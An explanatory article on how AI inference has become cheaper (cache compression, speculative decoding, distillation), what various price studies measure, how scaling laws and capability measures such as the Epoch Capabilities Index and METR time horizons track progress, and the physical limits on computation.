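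A server can also move caches to cheaper memory outside the chip, but it may then have to wait to retrieve them. *CXL-SpecKV* (2025) tries to avoid the wait by predicting which parts of a cache the model will need next. It reports 3.2 times the throughput and a 2.8-fold reduction in memory cost.

Compression makes the caches themselves smaller. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) describes a survey of three approaches: keeping only selected tokens, quantizing the cache, and compressing the attention calculation that uses it. KIVI, a method cited in *Beyond Compression Ratio* (2026), stores the cache at 2 bits per number. In the table's example, that would shrink each conversation from 10 GB to about 1.25 GB. With 4-bit weights, 52 conversations would fit instead of 6, and total output would rise about eightfold, ignoring the work of unpacking the numbers.

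Compressing the cache brings a larger gain here than compressing the weights further, but it is about as hard to repeat, since a 2-bit cache can be halved only once more, to 1 bit. Dropping tokens can save more, but the model can't recover a discarded detail, such as a phone number on page 3 that it may not need until page 90. How many tokens can be dropped therefore depends on how much of the earlier text the task requires.

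### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle while the chip reads from memory. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking five tokens takes barely longer than generating one, because most of the time goes into reading the weights. The method keeps a proposed token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft model's. After a rejection, the large model supplies a replacement from a corrected distribution. These rules give every possible output the same probability as if the large model had worked alone, so the method does not reduce quality.

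If each proposed token has the same chance a of being accepted, and the draft model proposes k tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this comes to 3.4 tokens. If the draft model takes 5% as long per token as a pass of the large model, four proposals add 20% to the time, and the speed-up is 2.8×. With 20 proposals, each pass yields almost 5 tokens but takes twice as long as a pass of the large model alone, so the speed-up falls to 2.5×. The number of tokens per pass cannot exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 5 here, however many the draft model proposes. Better draft models raise a, but they also take longer to run.

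The method helps less on a busy server, where large batches leave few arithmetic units idle and work on rejected tokens displaces useful work. It also takes memory because, as *CXL-SpecKV* notes, a server often has to keep several versions of the KV cache for the candidate continuations.

### Distillation and shorter reasoning

The methods so far make the same model cheaper to run, while distillation replaces it with a smaller one. The smaller model, called the student, learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that actually came next. If those probabilities are unavailable, the student can learn from the teacher's written answers and reasoning. A student with 30 billion parameters needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token, and a tenth as much memory for its weights, as a teacher with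 300 billion.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also predicts that a model below some minimum size cannot have strong general abilities as an agent, however it is trained, though nobody has established what that size is. Unlike the serving methods, distillation becomes useful again each time a better teacher model appears, so its long-run contribution depends on progress in frontier models.

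Developers can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million for about the same score. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of three, much less than the drop in tokens.

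### The price of a fixed benchmark score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the price of a given benchmark score had fallen. (Hans Gundlach also led the earlier study of transformers and LSTMs.) They took old token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. They then fitted

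log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × performance + b₂ × time

where performance is the log-odds of the benchmark score, and b₂ shows how fast the price changes when performance stays the same. Their main results cover models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, from April 2024 to November 2025.

To estimate how much of the fall came from better methods, they repeated the fit with open-weight models only. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Then they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year.

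| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

Their headline range of 5× to 10× a year comes from the first row, and their estimate that algorithms contribute about 3× comes from the last. "Algorithms" here means everything other than hardware and competition, including better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts and serving software. Replacing the 30% figure for hardware with Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% more performance per dollar each year would still leave the last row at about 3×.

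Which models are included matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the hardware-adjusted price fell 1.9× a year on AIME, and the price on GPQA Diamond rose slightly. They suggest that many developers were optimizing for something else, such as speed or other abilities. The 3× estimate therefore describes the best available value for money and overstates the improvement in a typical open model. It also rests on only 35 price observations for GPQA Diamond and 30 for AIME, and the 90% intervals run from about 1.4× to 7.9×.

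*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found a faster fall by tracking the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about $0.30 a question in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 less than 18 months later. This price fell 725-fold, whereas a rate of 13× a year would give at most a 47-fold fall over the same period.

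The example is extreme partly because it starts soon after models first reached that score. Roodman and Bye report that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75× a year at first, but only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors and better technology drive the price down. The decline is also uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost of a given FrontierMath score changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

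Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, objected that AI companies make large losses, so part of the fall in prices may come from investors subsidizing users. A subsidy would add to the measured rate of decline only if it had grown as a share of cost. A company that always charged half of what its service cost would still have to halve its costs to halve its price.

### A slower fall for the whole market

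*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures price changes across the market, where many models cost far more than the cheapest ones of similar ability. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices and used 4,605 benchmark scores to place models on one scale of capability. A matched-model index, which tracks each model's price for as long as it is on sale, fell about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms) from January 2025 to July 2026.

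An index of that kind misses most of the progress because sellers seldom change the price of an existing model. They introduce a better one at a similar price instead. Zhu therefore also fitted a hedonic regression, a standard method for products whose quality changes quickly:

log(price) = α + β × capability + (effect of the month)

The month effects measure how the price changes at constant capability. This index fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose by 0.07 log points a year, but the models on sale also became more capable. At the going price for capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 log points a year, so the price at constant capability changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51.

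The size of the fall depends on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on that scale showed signs that developers might have trained on the questions. Without those six, the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, but the yearly fall shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, and its interval included zero. The fall can change even when the order doesn't, because a price index depends on how far apart models are in capability. The fall was also uneven over time. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, when prices for models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first entered the panel, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

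The first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, from August 2026, reported faster falls of 0.10 for matched models and 0.73 after adjusting for quality. It also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. In November, Zhu revised the first two figures after finding that August's prices came from a different kind of source than those for earlier months. He also withdrew the result about tasks, because he had applied token counts per task that Artificial Analysis measured only once, in the summer of 2026, to every earlier month. Depending on the method, the price per task rose 0.31 or 0.79 a year or fell 0.48, and every interval included zero.

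### How the price studies fit together

An invented example shows how such different rates can occur together. Model A costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, so each answer costs 1 cent. A year later, A is still on sale at the same price, alongside two new models. B is more capable and also costs $10 per million tokens, but it uses 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, so each answer costs 5 cents. C is a distilled model that is as capable as A. It costs $1 per million tokens and also uses 1,000 tokens per answer, so each answer costs a tenth of a cent.

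The matched-model index shows no change, because A's price is the same. The lowest price for matching A has fallen to a tenth of what it was. A customer who always uses the best model now pays five times as much per answer. A quality-adjusted average shows a moderate fall, because it gives A's unchanged price as much weight as C's.

| Study | What it holds fixed | Change in price per year |
|---|---|---|
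| Zhu, matched models | The model and its seller | falls 1.07× |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Capability, averaged over the market, per token | falls 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, among the best-value models | falls 5× to 10× |
| Roodman | Benchmark score, by the cheapest route | falls 13× |

Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap. Even the lowest price per token among highly capable models fell only about 2.3× a year in Zhu's data. His prices per task cover 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's data, and a price per token misses any saving from shorter answers. The studies also cover different periods. The measured rate also depends on how models are weighted. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7× a year when each listing counted equally and about 22× when listings were weighted by tokens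 used. That sample comes from a single marketplace, but it suggests that including little-used listings makes the market-wide price decline slower.

All of these results are also compatible with a stable price per task, although the data don't show that the price has been stable. If the price per token falls to a third and a newer model uses three times as many tokens, the customer pays the same per task and probably gets a better answer.

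### From cheap inference to higher capability

Cheaper inference can raise capability directly if customers spend the savings on test-time compute. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and a program can check its answers. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, a customer who could afford ten attempts can afford 100, which raises the chance of at least one correct answer from about 40% to more than 99%. Without a reliable check, the customer may be unable to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones.

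This raises the chance of success without lowering the cost per correct answer. With a 5% success rate, single attempts cost an average of 20 times the price of one attempt per correct answer (1 ÷ 0.05). Paying for ten attempts every time raises the success rate to 40%, but the cost per correct answer rises to about 25 times the price of one attempt (10 ÷ 0.40). *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which judges models by the expected cost of a correct answer, similarly found that common ways of using extra computation at inference rarely brought meaningful savings.

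Cheap tokens also make it affordable to run many more agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 million and 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones. More agents help with work that splits into independent parts, such as searching a large codebase for errors, but they help much less with a problem that none of them can solve.

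Cheaper inference lets developers run more reinforcement learning attempts on the same budget. Suppose a developer wants 10 successful attempts at each of 10,000 problems, the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and each try takes 20,000 tokens. The attempts would cost $20 million at $10 per million tokens, and $2 million at $1. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it could not do before with any amount of test-time compute, so using cheaper inference for this training can extend the frontier of model capability.

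In reinforcement learning, the model being trained usually has to make the attempts it learns from, so only some savings help. Better batching, quantization and chips do, because they lower the cost of running a model of any given size. A distilled model that matches last year's best does not make the attempts of this year's larger model cheaper. Some of the fall in published prices therefore does not reduce the cost of training a new frontier model with reinforcement learning.

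Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of synthetic data, which is training material that models generate. A developer might have a model write solutions to programming problems, run them, and keep only those that pass the tests. If this filter keeps one token in ten, a trillion usable tokens require generating ten trillion. That would cost $100 million at $10 per million tokens and $10 million at $1. If human-written text runs short, cheaper synthetic data would ease the shortage. The filter matters more than the price, because a model trained on unchecked output also learns its mistakes. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, the filtered data can be better than the generating model's average output.

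### Old capabilities and the frontier

Catch-up gains can continue for years after the best models stop improving. Developers could still train small models on the best models' outputs, chips would still improve, and competitors would still cut their markups. Rapidly falling prices are therefore weak evidence about whether the best models are still improving.

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model, the one with the record score, rose between 3× and 18× a year, depending on the benchmark. This can happen even while inference gets cheaper. In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times more. Rising costs could make frontier models too expensive for many customers and could slow reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts.

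Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, has argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so the gains make each use of the model more expensive. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. If a task costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, and the cost falls tenfold a year, the same task costs $500 two years later. Ord's point still applies to the newest abilities, because their costs have not yet fallen.

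The scores models reach at a fixed price are more informative than how fast the price of a given score falls, because they show whether the same budget keeps buying more ability. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, progress among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, was about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. On AIME, a mathematics test, it was only about 15% slower. A large part of the progress in science questions therefore came with higher spending on inference, while most of the progress in mathematics did not. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of inference.

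If model capability stopped improving, prices might eventually show it. Roodman's average price decline of 13× a year combines recently reached levels of performance, whose prices fall very quickly, with older ones, whose prices fall more slowly. If models stopped reaching new levels, the existing ones would all grow older, and the average decline would slow towards 4.7× a year or less. That change would take a year or two to become visible, and slower progress in serving methods or chips could produce the same pattern.

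## Does more effective compute still buy more capability?

The best models kept improving on every broad measure through November 2026, and on some they improved faster than before. The return on compute depends on how capability is measured. While effective compute has grown exponentially, prediction error has fallen slowly towards a floor, combined benchmark scores have risen in roughly a straight line, and the length of tasks models can complete has grown exponentially.

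### The compute needed to halve the loss

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a simple power law to the relationship between loss L and training compute C:

L ∝ 1 / C^0.05

Each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about 3.4%, so halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. If effective compute grows 4.5× a year, as in the earlier fixed-budget example, that increase takes about nine years.

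The Chinchilla formula can also be written in terms of compute alone, as Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, shows. If a developer always divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, the two reducible terms shrink together:

L − E ∝ 1 / C^κ, where κ = αβ / (α + β)

With the original exponents, κ is about 0.154. Halving the excess loss (the part above the floor E) therefore takes about 90 times the compute, or three years of growth at 4.5× a year. The table starts from Chinchilla's loss of 1.92 nats per token.

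| Increase in compute | Years at 4.5× a year | Total loss remaining, Kaplan's law | Excess loss remaining, Chinchilla fit | Total loss, Chinchilla fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.5 | 89% | 70% | 1.85 |
| 90× | 3.0 | 80% | 50% | 1.81 |
| 1,000× | 4.6 | 71% | 35% | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000× | 9.2 | 50% | 12% | 1.72 |

The factors of a million and 90 differ so much because the first is for halving the total loss, while the second is for halving only the part above the floor. Kaplan's law has no floor. Under the Chinchilla fit, a loss of 1.92 can't be halved, because the floor is 1.69. The two curves are still similar over a limited range. On the Chinchilla curve, the exponent for total loss is κ × (L − E) / L, which is about 0.05 near 10²⁰ FLOP, a scale that the 2020 experiments covered, and about 0.02 at Chinchilla's own scale. The factor of 90 is also uncertain. It falls to about 50 with the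 corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit.

Neither number measures usefulness, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are routine. Suppose one token in a thousand is a decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token there from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only about 0.002 nats (ln 9 ÷ 1,000). Slightly better predictions of punctuation and common phrases could lower the loss by much more, and users would hardly notice.

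### Ord's case for poor returns

Toby Ord argues that, under the scaling laws, extra compute brings very poor returns. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, Kaplan's exponent means the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor. Ord points out that in most fields, needing 70 times the resources for a visible improvement would count as a failure to scale.

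He makes a similar point about the charts OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. They showed o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising in a straight line with both training compute and test-time compute. But the compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor. In computer science, needing exponentially more resources for steady gains is usually a sign of brute force.

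Brute force can make accuracy rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. For example, a test's problems might range evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from ones a model almost always solves to ones it solves once in a million attempts. If a program can recognize correct answers, ten attempts per problem solve roughly the easiest sixth, a hundred attempts solve another sixth, and so on until the model has solved everything. The slope depends partly on how widely the test's problems vary in difficulty. If better training makes every hard problem ten times as likely to be solved on each attempt, the model reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the attempts.

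Ord also argues that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for each step without changing how fast that compute rises from one step to the next. This fits most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers is an exception. With their fitted exponents, halving the excess loss takes about 31,000 times the compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times for a transformer. Both factors are far above Chinchilla's 90, so the estimate depends heavily on the models and text used for the fit. The comparison between the two designs is more reliable than either number.

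### Convergence between large and small developers

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that, because of diminishing returns, developers with small budgets will approach the leaders' performance even if the leaders' spending grows exponentially faster. In their model, developers train on next-token prediction over a fixed distribution of text. Everyone benefits from better chips and methods, and the extra compute that leaders can buy reduces the loss by less and less. They use benchmark data and theoretical arguments to support treating differences in loss as differences in capability.

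Suppose two developers start at Chinchilla's scale. The follower keeps its budget constant, and efficiency gains increase its effective compute 4.5× a year. The leader has the same gains but also raises its spending 3.5× a year, so its effective compute grows almost 16× a year.

| Year | Leader's spending ÷ follower's | Follower's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Difference | Follower's excess ÷ leader's |
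|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.182 | 0.150 | 0.032 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.091 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 22,500 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 3.4 million | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 10 |

The difference in loss peaks after about three years and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending thousands of times as much. If both started at $100 million, the leader's training run in year 8 would cost over $2 trillion.

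In the last column, however, the follower falls further behind, as its excess loss grows from 1.2 times the leader's to ten times. The developers converge if ability depends on the difference in loss, but the leader keeps pulling away if it depends on the ratio, perhaps because a tenfold cut in mistakes allows much longer tasks. We can't tell from the scaling law which is right.

The model's other assumptions also favor convergence. In practice, small developers benefit less from methods that work better at larger scale, and leaders do not have to keep training on a fixed distribution of text. They can add reinforcement learning, commission data from experts and generate new problems, which changes what their AI systems learn as well as how well those systems predict text.

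The makers of open-weight models, who usually have less compute, have not so far narrowed the gap with the leaders. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the open model DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points behind the best model when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was 4 points behind that November, and Kimi K3 was 5 points behind in July 2026. These scores are a weak test of convergence, because each is uncertain by about 3 points, the developers' budgets have not stayed constant, and the model that predicts convergence also predicts that the gap will widen first.

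### Exponential inputs and steady progress

Logarithmic returns can still produce steady progress if the input grows exponentially. Suppose a score rises by b points with every tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the score rises by b × log₁₀ g points each year. At 4.5× a year and 10 points per tenfold increase, this comes to 6.5 points a year.

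Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, works out the equivalent for loss. His relative-loss equation is

R(t) = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1) / (γ × ln 2))^(−κ)

where R(t) is the loss after t years as a share of the starting loss, and γ is the number of times efficiency doubles each year. The fraction inside the brackets is the compute added since the start, measured in units of the first year's compute. It grows exponentially if efficiency keeps doubling, and only in proportion to time if efficiency stays constant.

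Lu uses an exponent of 0.048 and a target of 68% of the starting loss. With constant efficiency, reaching the target would take about 3,000 times the GPUs or 3,000 years. If efficiency doubled every two years, as transistor counts do under Moore's law, it would take about 20 years. If it doubled every six months, it would take about six years.

The 2025 version has no floor for the loss. With Lu's starting loss of 1.0, its target is 0.68 nats per token, less than half the Chinchilla floor. Lu's 2026 version corrects this by applying the same equation to the excess loss above the floor. With κ at 0.154 and efficiency growing 4.5× a year, the excess falls to 53% of its starting value after three years and to about a tenth after ten. If efficiency stayed constant, 69% would remain after ten years.

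So fast efficiency growth offsets much of the diminishing returns. But the equation assumes that efficiency keeps doubling and doesn't explain why it would. It also assumes constant power use and adds up the compute from every year, as if each new model inherited all the training of earlier ones. Even if progress is steady in percentage terms, the absolute gains shrink. On the Chinchilla curve, 4.5× annual growth lowers the loss by 0.048 nats in the first year and 0.006 in the tenth.

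### Small errors and long tasks

A small improvement in accuracy can make a large difference to long tasks. If a task has n steps, a model makes a serious mistake in each step with probability e, and it can't recover from mistakes, it completes the task with probability

(1 − e)^n

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes 37% of 100-step tasks, while one with a 0.1% error rate completes 90%. The longest task that a model completes half the time has about 0.69 / e steps, where e is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. If the error rate fell by a constant percentage each year, the length of feasible tasks would therefore grow exponentially.

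However, loss is probably falling too slowly to explain the recent growth in task length by itself. Even for the leader in the example above, with both spending and efficiency rising, excess loss falls by about 35% a year. If errors fell in proportion, feasible tasks would become about 1.5 times as long each year, but they have recently become about ten times as long, as described below. Models have probably also become better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, a skill that reinforcement learning can reward directly but next-token loss hardly measures.

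Ord acknowledges that poor technical returns can coexist with good financial ones. A system that completes 37% of its tasks may need a person to check everything, while one that completes 90% may be able to take over much of the work. If customers will pay far more for the second system, the extra compute can be worth its cost.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the clearest measure of general progress because it compares models across many overlapping benchmarks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that, among models that set a record on release, scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models before them.

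GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, almost exactly on the line that Epoch AI had fitted to models up to June. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of the line's 90% interval for that date (164 to 174) and above its prediction of about 168. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart caution in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable's score is just one data point. They also list Astra at 169 rather than 166, which puts the two models 5 points apart, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI had recently changed its scoring method, but the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, so it probably does not explain all of Astra's 3-point increase.

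The index shows no sign of a slowdown, but its straight line doesn't refute Ord, because logarithmic returns and exponentially growing compute would produce the same line. Also, ten points near the top of the scale don't necessarily represent as much additional ability as ten points near the bottom.

Using more computation for each answer seems to improve a given model only modestly, at least on the index's mix of tests. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use this extra test-time compute. On the index, o3-pro scored 0.5 points above o3, GPT-5.2 Pro 1.8 points above GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro 3 points above GPT-5.5. All of these gains are within the margin of error, and the largest equals less than three months of progress in new models. A new model can also score higher in less time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly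 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

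chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^s)

T is the time a person needs for a task, H is the model's time horizon, and s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the model has a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, H measures a task's difficulty for people. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

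*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about 10× a year. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest doubling time is about 110 days. The August post also observed that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps.

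The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR might also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

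Some doublings of a model's time horizon take more improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. Leading models passed this easy stretch before the recent speed-up in horizon growth, so it can't explain the speed-up. His data do not establish how difficulty rises on METR's newest and longest tasks.

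An exponential trend in time horizons does not rule out a later ceiling. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

### Work without a clear right answer

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR's November tests included some that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results show that models are weaker at such tasks, not that progress has stopped.

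The results are similar for ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Part of the difference in length is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most real work. The slower growth is harder to explain that way, and if it continued,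 it would mean that extra compute adds much less useful work than the extrapolated horizons suggest. But four months is a short period, and staff may give models different tasks as the models change.

### Why a saturated benchmark looks like a plateau

A benchmark score can flatten while the underlying ability keeps growing at the same pace. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute triples a model's odds of answering a question correctly (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

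| Tenfold increases in compute | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 6 |
| 6 | 81 to 1 | 99% | 2 |

The odds tripled each time in the last three rows, but someone who saw only those rows might conclude that compute had stopped helping, while the middle rows alone might suggest that returns will never diminish. Mistakes in the answer key make the plateau start earlier, because a perfect model scores 96% if 4% of the official answers are wrong.

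Evaluators respond by adding harder tests. METR (2026) wrote that even an expanded set of tasks had relatively few that the newest models could not complete, and it came to treat any horizon above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. For its November report, METR needed longer tasks to measure further progress. Artificial Analysis switched its Intelligence Index to a harder version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and added a private test of office automation. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the new version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. These scores can be compared with each other but not with scores from earlier versions, because replacing easy questions with hard ones can lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed.

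Replacing tests also affects what the long-run trends measure. New tests need tasks that models can't yet do but evaluators can still grade, and these are easiest to find in mathematics and programming. An index that relies on such tasks could keep rising even if progress in other areas had slowed.

### Efficiency and spending in the same trend

Neither the index nor the time horizons can show how much of the improvement came from better efficiency and how much from higher spending, because both grew at the same time. Physical training compute at the frontier has grown about 5× a year. The return on effective compute then depends on how fast one believes methods have improved:

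| Assumed gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute | Index points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× a year | 8× a year | 16 |
| 3× a year | 15× a year | 12 |
| 10× a year | 50× a year | 8 |

All three rows produce the same observed rise of 14 points a year. Efficiency estimates based on benchmark scores can't show which row is right, because they already depend on an assumption about how much capability compute adds.

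Faster progress is ambiguous in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3× to 3× and reports that METR observed no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some of the recent speed-up may have come from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than from greater research effort. Release data don't help much either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that is more capable than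 its predecessor, up to 30% faster and lower in price, but doesn't compare their training costs.

Comparing models of different sizes that one company trained with the same methods avoids the problem, because only the compute changes. Meta's Llama models are the best public example, and Epoch AI's scores allow a rough calculation. Within each family, Meta trained every size listed here on about the same amount of text, so compute rose in proportion to the number of parameters.

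| Models | Increase in compute | Gain on the index | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10× | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 8.8× | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion parameters | 5.8× | 3.5 | 5 |

Capability rose with each increase in compute, but the gain per tenfold increase shrank at larger scale. The last row is the least certain because the two models' scores have overlapping 90% intervals. Meta also used the largest model to improve the post-training of the smaller ones, which would have narrowed the gap. Because Meta enlarged the models without adding training text, the comparison understates what more compute could achieve if it were balanced between model size and text.

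Gains from post-training have been larger. GPT-4o scored 129 in May 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 fifteen months later. SemiAnalysis reports that both were built on the same base model. At the rates in the Llama table, gaining those 21 points would have taken between about 25 times and more than 10,000 times the pre-training compute. OpenAI also spent much more on reinforcement learning over that period, and its reasoning models use more computation for each answer. The gain therefore combines better methods with extra compute that OpenAI moved from pre-training to later stages, and no public data show how much each contributed.

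## How far away are the physical and mathematical limits?

In principle, chips could become millions of times more energy-efficient, but the transistor technology behind today's AI chips can probably improve only about 100 times more. A single training run faces a nearer limit, because delays in moving data would start to waste chip time at around 10²⁸ FLOP. A proof from November 2026 settled how fast the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices must grow with their size, but it has little effect on real chips.

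### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must release when it destroys information. His result follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules (J) per kelvin. A stored bit that could be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so

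Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J for each erased bit.

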